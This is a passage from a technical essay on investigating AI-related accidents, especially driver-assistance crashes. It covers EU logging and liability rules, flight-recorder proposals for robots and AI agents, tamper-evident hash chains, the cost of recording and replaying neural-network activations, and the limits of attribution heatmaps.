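Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant to help people spot dangerous situations and monitor the system after it goes on sale. The Act lists what to record only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

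The companies that supply and use high-risk systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is much shorter than a typical NTSB investigation, so a company may lawfully have deleted a log by the time investigators realise they need it and ask for it.

Article 73 may be more useful to an investigator than Article 12. It requires a supplier to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 if somebody has died. The supplier must also investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This should keep the supplier from retraining or replacing a neural network before anyone else can look at it.

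The Act set its requirements for high-risk AI, including logging, to start on August 2, 2026 for most uses and on August 2, 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. The requirements largely don't apply to cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle law. The Commission only has to take the Act's standards for high-risk AI into account when writing new vehicle rules.

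The EU's new Product Liability Directive works through compensation claims instead. It counts software, including AI, as a product and covers products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

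The directive also helps claimants when the evidence is available but nobody can interpret it. If technical complexity makes a defect, or its link to the injury, excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that it is likely. The court then presumes it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

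This is a sensible way to decide who pays for an injury that nobody can fully explain, and it gives manufacturers a reason to keep records that might clear them. It is less useful to safety investigators, because engineers can't learn what to repair from a presumed defect. Manufacturers also have to disclose only the evidence they have, not data they never recorded, although selling a product without a legally required recorder could itself lead to a presumption of defect.

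### What designers have proposed

The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. In 2022, they and their colleagues proposed a draft open standard for such recorders in social robots, which interact with people, for instance as companions or carers. The recorder stores sensor readings, motor actions and the control software's decisions, each with the time it occurred.

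Recording decisions as well as movements improves on a car's EDR. If a care robot stays still after someone falls, the log might show whether it failed to detect the fall or detected it and decided not to call for help. This works best when engineers have written the decisions as separate, named steps that the software can store, which an end-to-end network does not have.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, proposes a fuller record. The activity logs would include the agent's instructions, the outside material it read, its actions and its chain of thought, which is the text a language model writes as its reasoning before it answers or acts. Information about the agent's tools matters because an agent may do damage simply by trusting a faulty tool or having more permissions than it needs.

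They would also have companies keep the exact model version and the random seed. A supplier may update a model without changing its name, so an investigator who tests the agent a month later may be testing different weights. The seed is the number that starts the program's random choices. A language model often chooses its next piece of text by chance, so the same model may delete a file in one run and leave it alone in the next. With the seed, investigators can in principle repeat the same random choices.

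Finally, investigators would get access to the model itself, which has no equivalent in any recorder rule for cars. This access may be more useful than a longer log because it lets investigators ask questions that nobody had thought of before the accident, while a log contains only what its designers expected to matter.

### Who gets to read the data

Part 563 requires manufacturers to ensure that a tool for reading the mandatory EDR data is commercially available, but this requirement does not cover data outside the standard. The NTSB needed Ford's help to read the BlueCruise data, and Ford needed a special tool from the supplier of its driver monitoring system. Without that help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

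Someone also has to know that a crash happened before it can be investigated. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and about the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB called. Ford's wireless data programs did not report whether airbags had gone off. Tesla, whose cars often report crashes automatically, filed about 85 percent of the partial-automation crash reports that NHTSA received between July 2021 and December 2025. The NTSB doubts that differences between the systems explain the whole gap between Tesla and other manufacturers, and recommends that NHTSA require automatic crash notification.

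The UN's approach to access is more open. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes an interface for DSSAD data that follows a publicly available standard, whether the data are stored in the car or elsewhere. That would have removed the need for a supplier's special tool. But outsiders also need documentation to understand entries such as the default value "moving" in the Philadelphia log.

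A lawsuit over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, shows how much can depend on what the manufacturer says. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged ran through a T-junction while its driver was reaching for his phone. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Within minutes, the car sent crash data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy.

During the case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the data. Their expert then recovered evidence of the upload from the car's Autopilot computer, and the file turned out to be on Tesla's servers. Tesla admitted it had handled the matter badly but denied hiding anything. In August 2025, a jury found the company 33 percent responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in early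 2026, and Tesla has said it will appeal.

The claims were about Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings to drivers, so the jury did not have to decide what had happened inside a neural network. The dispute also does not prove that Tesla acted in bad faith. But if the plaintiffs had accepted the company's first answer, everyone would have kept believing that the record did not exist. They found it only because they had access to the car's hardware and could pay an expert to examine it, which most crash victims cannot do.

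Manufacturers have serious reasons for restricting access. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most companies that sell cars in the United States, objects that the Global Technical Regulation would open DSSAD data to "authorized entities" without defining them or specifying what legal process they must follow. It also objects to making location data available through a car's infotainment screen, where presumably anyone in the car could see it. Exterior cameras also film passers-by, and longer recordings capture more of them. The US Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes EDR data the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need consent or a court order to get it, except in federal safety investigations.

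The Alliance also worries about trade secrets and lawsuits. Safety documents reveal how a company designs and tests its system, and a reviewer might see the work of several competitors. American courts let the parties in a lawsuit demand large quantities of internal documents from each other. If lawyers can quote frank analyses of failures in court, engineers may stop writing them, which would make accidents more likely.

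These are good arguments for controlling who sees the data, but not for letting the manufacturer decide whether to grant access. Whether automation was on, and whether it warned the driver, is hardly a trade secret. For sensitive material, the Alliance itself proposes confidentiality agreements and public versions with the secrets removed. Despite its objections, it also urged the US government to vote for the regulation. American law already keeps safety investigations partly separate from liability, because the parties to a damages suit cannot use the NTSB's accident reports as evidence. Investigators could inspect software or weights under similar protection. The public would then have to trust the investigators' account, which is better than trusting the manufacturer's.

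### How to tell whether someone has changed a log

Even with full access, an outsider needs to verify that the file is the one the car wrote. The usual tool for this is a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single character of the data produces a completely different string, and the function is designed to make it practically impossible to find other data that give the same string.

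A recorder can use hashes to link its entries into a chain. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the log entries and H is the hash function, the recorder computes

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

so that every hash depends on the new entry and on the hash before it. Suppose someone later changes the third entry from "no vehicle" to "vehicle". Then h₃ no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. To hide the change, the forger would have to recompute the rest of the chain.

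A digital signature makes the log harder to forge. The recorder signs the latest hash with a secret key kept in a protected chip, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. A forger without the secret key can recompute the hashes but cannot produce a valid signature for them.

But the manufacturer may control both the chip and the software that writes the log, so it could rebuild the chain and sign it again. Someone could also cut off the last few seconds and present an earlier signed hash as the final one, which would still pass the check. To prevent both, the car can regularly send its latest hash to an independent body, such as a regulator. The hash is only a few dozen bytes and reveals almost nothing about the journey, so sending it protects privacy and trade secrets better than sending the log itself. If the Tesla in Key Largo had sent an independent body a hash of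 its crash data, the plaintiffs would have had proof that a file existed and could have checked whether Tesla had produced the right one.

The method reveals tampering but cannot prevent it. A company can still delete the data, leaving investigators with a hash and nothing to check it against. A valid signature also doesn't mean that the entries are correct. If the module in Philadelphia had signed its log, the signature would have covered the misleading "moving" entries too.

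## Can a network's internal state be recorded, or recomputed after the accident?

A car could record its networks' activations as well as their outputs. No recorder rule requires this, and the amount of data would make it expensive. But investigators may not need the recording, because a network given the same input should compute the same activations again.

### How much data a full recording would take

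ResNet-50, a widely used image network, makes a convenient example because researchers have counted its activations. *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020) gives 11.1 million for one image of 224 by 224 pixels, counting the outputs of all the convolutional layers. At two bytes each, that is 22 MB. Eight cameras running at 30 frames a second produce 240 images a second, so a full recording takes

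11.1 million × 2 bytes × 240 ≈ 5.3 GB per second

or 160 GB for 30 seconds. The images themselves, at one byte per pixel for each of three colours, take 1.1 GB. The activations therefore need about 150 times as much space as the pixels they came from.

*CrypTFlow2* (2020), a paper on private computation, gives a total of 9.0 million for the same network because it counts only the steps that replace negative numbers with zero. Both figures are low for a real car, because the number of activations in a convolutional layer grows with the number of pixels and a car's cameras have far more of them. The automotive camera in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (2022) produces images of 1920 by 1080 pixels, 41 times as many as in the example. Running ResNet-50 on full images from eight such cameras would produce about 220 GB of activations a second, or 6.6 TB in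 half a minute.

The total is also smaller in production systems. Before engineers install a network in a car, they usually convert it into a faster version with a program such as NVIDIA's TensorRT. According to NVIDIA's guide for its vehicle platform (2026), the converted network can compute with 8-bit integers, which halves the storage, and can merge several layers into one operation. One example in the guide merges a convolution, the removal of negative values and a pooling layer. In a ResNet-50 layer of the same size, the convolution alone produces 802,816 numbers, but the merged operation outputs only 200,704. The rest exist briefly inside the chip and normally never reach the memory from which a recorder could copy them.

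Engineers can mark particular values for recording, but this may prevent the merging and slow the network down. NVIDIA also offers a setting that exposes only the values that remain after the merging, which doesn't slow the network. NVIDIA suggests leaving this setting on to help with debugging unless leaked data is a concern.

Language models produce even more data relative to their input. A large model might, for example, have 80 layers and represent each token (a fragment of text) as a list of 8,192 numbers at each layer. At two bytes per number, saving these lists takes 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 1.3 MB per token, while a number identifying the token fits in four bytes. An agent that reads and writes 100,000 tokens during a task would produce about 131 GB of saved data.

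One list per layer also records only a small part of what the layer computes. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) compared 71 million intermediate values from a single attention block of a small model reading 4,000 tokens. That is about 18,000 values per token, and the model has 36 such blocks. Cankaya calls storing all activations infeasible, which is fair for a company serving millions of users. For one car and half a minute, it is demanding but possible, since 160 GB fits on an ordinary laptop drive.

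### Recording less

A car does not need to keep activations from uneventful driving. It can hold the latest 30 seconds in a rolling buffer, overwriting the oldest data, and save the buffer when a trigger such as a collision occurs. The new UN rules use a similar approach for pictures. The buffer limits how much storage the car needs, but the car still has to write 5.3 GB every second of every trip.

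A buffer also helps only if it is long enough and its trigger fires. Two seconds were too few in Philadelphia, and a near miss might not set off the trigger. Buffers suit AI agents even less, because there is often no impact to detect. For example, somebody may notice only a week later that an agent deleted the wrong files.

The car could also save fewer layers. ResNet-50's last convolutional layers produce 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 values, and the network then averages each map into a single number. Investigators can compute every later layer from the saved maps, but they can't reconstruct the earlier layers, because each layer discards information. In Philadelphia, a recording like this might have shown whether the Elantra left any trace in the last layers of the camera network. If it left none, investigators still wouldn't know where in the network the trace disappeared.

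In a system with several learned components, the most useful numbers to save are probably those passed between components, such as Waymo's embeddings. Investigators could then rerun the part that plans the path without reproducing everything the perception network did.

Storing activations at lower precision saves space at every layer. To store an activation x in 8 bits, the software divides it by a scale s, rounds the result to a whole number q and limits q to the range from −128 to 127. Multiplying q by s gives roughly the original value. If s is 0.1, an activation of 5.03 is stored as 50 and comes back as 5.0. An activation of 20 would be stored as 200, but the limit reduces it to 127, so it comes back as 12.7. Rounding can erase small differences and the limit shrinks extreme values, yet unusual activations may be what an investigator is looking for. If the network already computes with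 8-bit integers, storing those integers loses no information.

The table gives the cost of these options for ResNet-50 with eight cameras and small images:

| What the car saves for 30 seconds | Size | What investigators lose |
|---|---|---|
| All activations, two bytes each | 160 GB | Nothing |
| All activations, one byte each | 80 GB | Small differences, extreme values |
| The last maps | 1.4 GB | All earlier layers |
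| The averages of the last maps | 30 MB | Earlier layers and positions in the image |
| The images alone | 1.1 GB | Nothing, if a rerun works |

A more radical option is to store features, the patterns that a sparse autoencoder finds in the activations, instead of the activations themselves. A list of 50 active features, with four bytes to identify each and two for its strength, takes 300 bytes, compared with 16 KB for a list of 8,192 activations. But anything the autoencoder misses is permanently lost, because researchers who later train a better one will have no activations to use it on.

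### Running the network again

Saving only the images takes less space than saving the last maps, and could let investigators recompute every activation. In the example of the nine pixels and the edge filter, nobody has to store the activation of 20, because anyone with the pixels, the filter and the bias can compute it again. The same applies to all 11.1 million activations in ResNet-50. Rerunning the network, called replay, also lets investigators examine layers that nobody thought to record, use methods developed after the crash, and test changes to the input.

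An exact replay of a driving system requires more than the images, though:

- the data that entered the network, after any cropping, resizing or colour correction
- the weights, at the precision the car used, and the engine that ran them
- whatever the system remembered from earlier frames when the recording began
- the time and order in which sensor data reached each part of the software
- the state of any random number generator
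- a computer of the same type, or an exact imitation of one

The input has to be exact because a network may respond to details that people don't notice. Ordinary video compression removes such details, so a compressed video can look the same as the original and still produce different activations.

Keeping the weights takes little storage. ResNet-50's take up roughly 50 MB, little more than the activations from two images, and the manufacturer needs only one copy for each software version. It needs to keep old versions because the fleet's software may have changed several times before anyone asks about a crash.

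The weights alone may not be enough to recreate the engine. TensorRT times several ways of computing each layer and picks the fastest, so when two are almost equally fast, random variations in timing can decide the choice. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* warns that two builds of the same network typically won't give results that are identical down to the last bit. Engineers can reproduce the original choices if they kept the right logs and cache files from that build, but archiving the engine itself is safer. By default, NVIDIA guarantees that an engine works correctly only with the same operating system, type of processor, graphics chip and TensorRT version, so the manufacturer should also keep a working computer with the same setup.

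An accurate replay also needs the system's memory from earlier frames, which is easy to overlook. The Cruise car in San Francisco had been tracking the woman for more than 30 seconds before the situation became dangerous. If investigators had only the last 20 seconds of sensor data, their replay would start with no record of her and might produce different results. The car can avoid this problem by saving a copy of the system's memory every few seconds, so that every buffer contains a saved state from which to start the replay.

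A language model's input is all the text it received, including instructions, documents and tool responses. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends also keeping settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and a log of changes between versions. It noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. In those cases, a replay is possible only if the customer kept a copy.

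Even a perfect replay doesn't explain how the network came to have its weights. To investigate that, engineers need the training data and the settings of the training program. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) point out in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* that developers easily lose track of which version of a dataset they used to train a network. They recommend recording the dataset version, the random seeds, and the software and hardware versions used in training. If a replay shows that a network barely reacts to unlit cars, engineers with these records can check whether its training images included any.

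### Why a rerun can give different numbers

Computers keep only a limited number of digits when they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. With a bias of −1,000, the activation would be 0 in the first case and 10 in the second.

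The errors are usually much smaller than this, because chips normally keep about seven digits while adding. But the chips often round the finished sum to two or three digits before storing it, and a large network computes billions of sums, each of which feeds into others.

The order changes because a graphics chip can divide the work in different ways. One core can add 100 numbers in sequence, or five cores can add 20 each and then combine their subtotals. How the work is divided depends on the kernel, the small program that performs one operation on the chip. Software picks kernels for speed, and the fastest one depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size (the number of inputs the chip processes together).

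Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, shows how far the effects can spread. The company gave a large language model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, so that the model always chose the highest-scoring token. The model produced 80 different answers, although in theory they should all have been the same, and the most common answer appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and eight that he was born in "New York City".

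Thinking Machines Lab traced this kind of variation to changes in batch size. It found that cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which many engineers had blamed, usually play no part when a language model generates text. If a server processes exactly the same batch twice, it gets the same numbers. But batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which a user can't control or see. When the company switched to kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

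The repeatable version was slower, taking 42 seconds in a separate speed test with a smaller model, compared with 26 for the standard software. Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that repeatable kernels slow down every request, even when nobody needs repeatable answers. The slowdown seems to be shrinking, since the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reports little of it from the ones it built for its V4 models.

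Cankaya showed that investigators don't need special kernels if the operator keeps the right records. In tests with ordinary software, reruns matched to the last bit when the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, the batch size and the division of work between chips were the same. Different chips of the same type gave identical results. The only real randomness came from certain kernels for models with compressed weights, in which cores added their results in whatever order they finished.

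The batch size is one whole number per step, so logging it takes almost no storage. Logging it also raises few privacy problems, because in these tests only the number of other users' requests affected the results, not their content.

A minor update of NVIDIA's software left the results unchanged, but the activations differed by 1 to 5 percent between two versions further apart. An investigator who installs the current version instead of the original could get activations noticeably different from those that preceded the accident.

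Old chips are harder to keep than old software. *EigenAI* (2026) concludes that repeatable results require a single type of chip, because different generations round differently. Cankaya avoided this requirement by writing a program that imitates every rounding step of four NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. For a small language model, it reproduced the chips' results exactly. This could help investigations that begin years after a chip has gone out of production, but writing the program required detailed knowledge of each chip and kernel, and it covers data-centre chips, not the ones in cars.

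### Replaying a whole driving system

A car has some advantages over a shared server for recomputing a network's state, because other users' requests don't change the batch size and the software runs on known hardware. NVIDIA states that a compiled network, or "engine", on its vehicle platform gives the same output for the same input in the same environment, unless it contains a layer that generates random numbers or one that can pick arbitrarily between values meant for the same location. NVIDIA is describing its own product, so investigators should still test this claim on the engine from the crashed car.

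According to the guide, an input may also give a different result if it moves to another position in the batch or is batched with different inputs. If a car processes the images from its eight cameras as one batch, investigators need all eight images, in the original order, to reproduce the result for the forward camera.

Timing is a bigger problem. A driving system consists of many programs that run at the same time and send each other messages. If a program takes slightly longer than it did the first time, its message may arrive too late for the next step, which then uses older data. Such delays are normal because the time a network needs varies between runs, even on the same computer.

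In *RSLCPP*, Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with software that estimates a vehicle's position from lidar data. They ran it on the same recorded drive 100 times on each of several processors, using ROS 2, a common framework for connecting the programs in a robot. On one processor, the result was the same every time, but on two others it varied considerably. A fourth was too slow to keep up, and the position estimate failed completely. When they forced the programs to run in a fixed order, every run on every processor gave the same result.

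*Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that 30 runs of an identical driving simulation gave varying results even without simulated sensor noise. It attributes this to message timing and to the program that calculates the steering and speed commands. The test did not include a neural network, so the variation came from other parts of the system.

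Forcing a fixed order makes a replay repeatable, but not necessarily accurate. If the car's planner missed one detection because it arrived a few milliseconds late, a replay in which every message arrives on time will be wrong in the same way every time, and might even show the car braking. To reproduce the crash, investigators need a log of which data each program used in each step and when it finished, and the replay has to follow the logged order.

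### When a small difference matters

Most rounding differences have no effect on what a car does. Suppose a car brakes for an object when the network's score is at least 0.80, and rounding changes the score by 0.0001 when it is recomputed. If the original score was 0.95, the replay will reach the same decision, but if it was 0.80005, the recomputed score may be 0.79995, which is too low to trigger braking.

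A flipped decision can then affect later ones. In Tempe, if "bicycle" and "other" had almost equal scores in one frame, a tiny rounding difference could have changed the label, causing Uber's software to discard the object's history and predict a different path in the following frames. A replay could diverge from the original in this way even if every activation was nearly right at first.

If a decision flips between reruns, the replay still shows that the decision was close, so engineers should be suspicious of a repair that only just gets the recorded case right.

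Text generation has such a threshold at every token, and the model continues from whatever it has already written. If one run writes "Queens, New York" and another writes "New York City", both are correct, but each run then continues from different text. If an agent is choosing which command to run, a replay may do something quite different from what caused the damage.

Investigators can prevent this by giving the model each token from the original run, instead of letting it choose again, and computing the activations that led up to that token. Cankaya did this when comparing runs under different conditions. Rounding differences remain, but they can no longer change the sequence of tokens. If the transcript is complete and includes the chain of thought, investigators don't need the random seed. Similarly, in a driving system with separate stages, giving each stage the recorded output of the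 one before keeps an error in replaying the classifier from spreading to the planner.

### Checking a replay against the original

Investigators need some evidence from the original run to know whether a replay is accurate. A matching final label is weak evidence, because very different activations can all lead to "vehicle". A long log of outputs is stronger evidence. In Tempe, if a replay of the original software had produced the same label changes at the same moments, the match would have been unlikely to be chance, and investigators could have examined the classifier's activations with some confidence. The only rerun the NTSB describes used newer software, so it couldn't be used this way.

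A much stronger check needs very little storage. The car can compute a cryptographic hash of the activations in one late layer and save only the hash. Cankaya proposes this for language models, using the last layer's activations for the last token of a long text. Those activations depend on nearly everything the model computed before them, so if the hash matches, the replay has almost certainly reproduced the original computation. At 32 bytes per image, the eight-camera car would need about 230 KB for 30 seconds, compared with 160 GB for the activations themselves. A network with several outputs, such as one for objects and one for lane markings, would need a hash for each.

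The hash also lets outsiders detect when they've been given the wrong model. If a manufacturer supplies weights from a later version, by mistake or on purpose, the replay won't match. As with logs, this works only if an independent body already holds the hash.

For a long record, such as months of an agent's work, investigators can check a random sample. If a fraction p of the entries is false and they replay k of them, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

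1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one log entry in a thousand is false, replaying 3,200 randomly chosen entries gives investigators a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. But they should check every frame from the last seconds before a crash, because a single false entry there could hide the cause.

A mismatched hash doesn't show whether the replay was off by a rounding error or completely wrong. Hashes from several layers help to locate the problem. If the first layer's hash is different, the problem is probably in the images or their preparation. If the early layers match and later ones don't, the weights, the engine or the chip are more likely causes. A replay that matches for the first 50 frames and then fails suggests a problem with timing or memory.

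To measure the difference, investigators need some of the original numbers. Recording the averages of ResNet-50's last maps, at about 1 MB a second, would be enough for a rough comparison. Researchers who check language models run by other companies face the same problem, because those companies often use different chips and software. *TOPLOC* (2025) uses a hash that tolerates small numerical differences, and *DiFR* (2025) presents a way to check results when an exact match isn't possible. Neither method can determine how close a match a crash investigation needs, because that depends on how near the score was to the threshold for braking. An error of 0.001 is harmless if the score was 0.1 from the threshold, but could change the decision if it was 0.0005 away.

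## Can heatmaps show what the network was responding to?

An accurate replay gives investigators every activation that preceded a crash, but nobody can read millions of numbers per image. The usual way to condense them is an attribution map, or heatmap, for one chosen output. Researchers have proposed many ways to compute one, based on different ideas of what it means for part of an image to contribute to an output, so two maps of the same decision can look quite different.

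### Following the gradient

The simplest heatmap shows, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Take the edge filter that turned a patch of nine pixels into an activation of 20. Brightening a pixel in the right-hand column by 1 raises the activation by 1, brightening one in the left-hand column lowers it by 1, and brightening one in the middle column has no effect. These rates of change are the gradient, and here they equal the numbers in the filter. In a whole network, a program works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to find the gradient for every pixel.

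The gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes. On a patch of even brightness, the activation stays at 0 if any pixel gets slightly brighter, so the gradient is zero everywhere, even though a bigger change would activate the filter.

Integrated gradients gets around this by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline image, usually a black one, to the real image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formula, which for pixel j is

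IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xⱼ dα

Here S is the score, x is the image, x̄ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In practice, a program averages the gradient at a few dozen points along the path.

With a black baseline, the filter's sum for the patch with the edge is 24α − 4, so the activation stays at 0 for the first sixth of the path. Each bright pixel gets an attribution of 9 × 5/6 = 7.5, and each dark pixel gets −1 × 5/6, or about −0.8. The nine attributions add up to 20, which is the activation.

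With a baseline of brightness 9 everywhere, the bright pixels don't change along the path, so they get 0. Each dark pixel gets about 6.7, and the total is again 20. The two maps highlight opposite sides of the edge, although the network and the patch are the same.

The choice of baseline matters for crashes at night. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, because xⱼ − x̄ⱼ is zero. An unlit car would hardly show up on the map, even if the network responded strongly to its dark outline.

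### Grad-CAM by hand

Grad-CAM applies gradients to the maps of activations in a late convolutional layer instead of to the pixels. Karim, Li and Qin (2020), in *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents*, used it on a network that predicts crashes from dashcam video. If y is the score and Aₖ is the k-th map, with U rows and V columns, then

αₖ = (1/UV) Σᵤ Σᵥ ∂y/∂Aₖ(u,v)

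heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

The first line averages the gradient over each map to give the map a single weight. The second adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative results with zero.

Suppose a network has just two maps of 2 by 2 values, and the gradients of its "vehicle" score are as follows:

```
 A₁         A₂         gradient for A₁    gradient for A₂
5  1       0  4          0.4  0.2          -0.1  -0.3
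2  0       1  3          0.2  0.0           0.1  -0.1
```

The average gradient is 0.2 for the first map and −0.1 for the second. The top left cell of the heatmap is therefore 0.2 × 5 − 0.1 × 0 = 1.0, and the bottom left is 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.3. The cells on the right are negative (−0.2 and −0.3), so they become 0. A program then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, and the left half appears highlighted.

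The blank right half misleads anyone asking why the "vehicle" score was so low, because something there counted against "vehicle" and the last step of the formula erased it. The map is also coarse. ResNet-50's last maps have 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-pixel image, and a distant car may fit inside one.

### Hiding parts of the image

Occlusion needs no gradients. A program covers one square of the image, runs the network, records how far the score drops, and repeats this for the other squares. The method can miss important parts of the image when either of two parts is enough to keep the score high. Suppose the "vehicle" score is 0.9 if at least one tail light is visible and 0.1 if both are hidden. Covering either light alone leaves the score at 0.9, so occlusion assigns both lights an importance of zero.

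Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by revealing the parts one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each part adds. Whichever light comes first adds 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.4. The two attributions add up to 0.8, the full difference between seeing both lights and seeing neither. But 50 regions have more than a quadrillion combinations, so programs such as SHAP, the best known, test only a sample.

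The methods differ in what they require from the record:

| Method | What investigators need | Runs of the network per map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Exact input and weights | One, forwards and backwards |
| Integrated gradients | The same, plus a baseline | Dozens, forwards and backwards |
| Grad-CAM | Saved late maps and the weights of later layers | Part of one |
| Occlusion | Exact input and a way to run the network | Often hundreds |
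| Shapley values | The same as occlusion | Often thousands |

None of these methods requires the car to have recorded all its activations. For Grad-CAM, the last feature maps are enough. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) points out that methods that hide parts of the image also work on proprietary models. A manufacturer could let investigators run its network on altered images without handing over the weights.

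Gradients are harder to obtain because the compiled engines in cars are built to produce only outputs. Investigators would usually need the original, uncompiled network, whose activations may differ slightly from those in the car.

### Objects the detector missed

A classifier gives one set of scores for the whole image, but a driving system needs a detector, which draws a box around each object. The detector proposes many overlapping boxes, each with its own scores, and throws most of them away. When part of the image is hidden, the boxes move, so it isn't obvious which score to follow.

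Petsiuk and colleagues' method, D-RISE, starts with a target box and a label. It hides random parts of the image, typically 5,000 times, and each time finds the detector's proposed box that is most similar to the target. The similarity is the product of how much the boxes overlap, how well their labels match, and the detector's confidence that the proposed box contains any object. Parts of the image that tend to be visible when the similarity is high get a high score on the map.

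One image took about 70 seconds to process with one detector and 170 seconds with another. At the faster rate, processing all the images from eight cameras over 30 seconds would take nearly six days on a single chip, which is fast enough for an investigation that lasts a year.

Objects that the detector missed are the hardest to explain, and the most important for crashes like Philadelphia, where the detector reported nothing. D-RISE accepts any box as a target, so investigators can draw one around the missed car. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a backpack that a detector had missed, and the map highlighted its straps. They suggest that the network had recognised useful features and lost the object at a later step, such as the removal of duplicate boxes. If a map highlights nothing relevant, the network may never have learned the necessary features.

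Petsiuk and colleagues also wrote that gradient methods can't explain a missed object, because there is no detection to start from. *DExT* (2022) avoids this problem by starting from the candidate box nearest to the object. In one example, the candidate box for a missed motorcycle scored 0.13, below the threshold of 0.5. The map highlighted the fuel tank and the throttle, which are sensible places to look for a motorcycle, so it doesn't explain why the score was so low.

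Such maps are easy to overinterpret. *FireRescue* (2025), a paper on finding fire engines in drone images, concludes that Grad-CAM heatmaps "clearly reveal the reason" for an older detector's misses, because the maps show almost no response at the missed vehicles. This nearly restates that the detector missed them. It doesn't identify the cause, because darkness, an unusual angle or a gap in the training data could all produce the same blank area.

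Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*. They divide the image into 100 regions and add them one at a time to a blank image, each time choosing the region that most helps the detector find the true box and whose removal most hurts it. The explanation succeeds if, at some point, the detector finds the object with its normal confidence. It had failed to do so on the full image, so the regions still hidden apparently interfered with detection. In one example, they suspect that a corkboard behind the object was the cause.

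*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made the search faster and compared it with older methods on everyday objects that a detector had missed. The faster search found regions that, when hidden, restored the detection for 44 percent of the objects. The original search did so for 41 percent, D-RISE for 27 percent and Grad-CAM for 16 percent. On rare kinds of object, the best method succeeded for 30 percent and Grad-CAM for 5 percent. So even the best methods failed for most missed objects. A success shows that hiding certain regions is enough to restore the detection, but hiding others might have worked too.

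When a detector misses an object, the candidate boxes it rejected may be more useful than any heatmap. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) identifies four steps at which a typical detector can lose an object and works out which one failed. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) reports that when a detector misses a traffic sign, its internal maps usually still respond somewhere, often at the sign's location. If the Ford in Philadelphia had logged its rejected boxes and their scores, investigators would have known whether the camera software had found a possible car and dismissed it or had never proposed one. Such a log would take up far less space than the activations.

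### Maps that barely depend on the network

Until 2018, researchers often judged attribution methods by whether the maps looked sensible. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced all the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change beyond recognition as the weights are replaced.

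Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map throughout, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. It still showed a neat outline of a bird when the network could no longer recognise anything. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird's outline remained visible, but which pixels counted for or against the label became random almost immediately.

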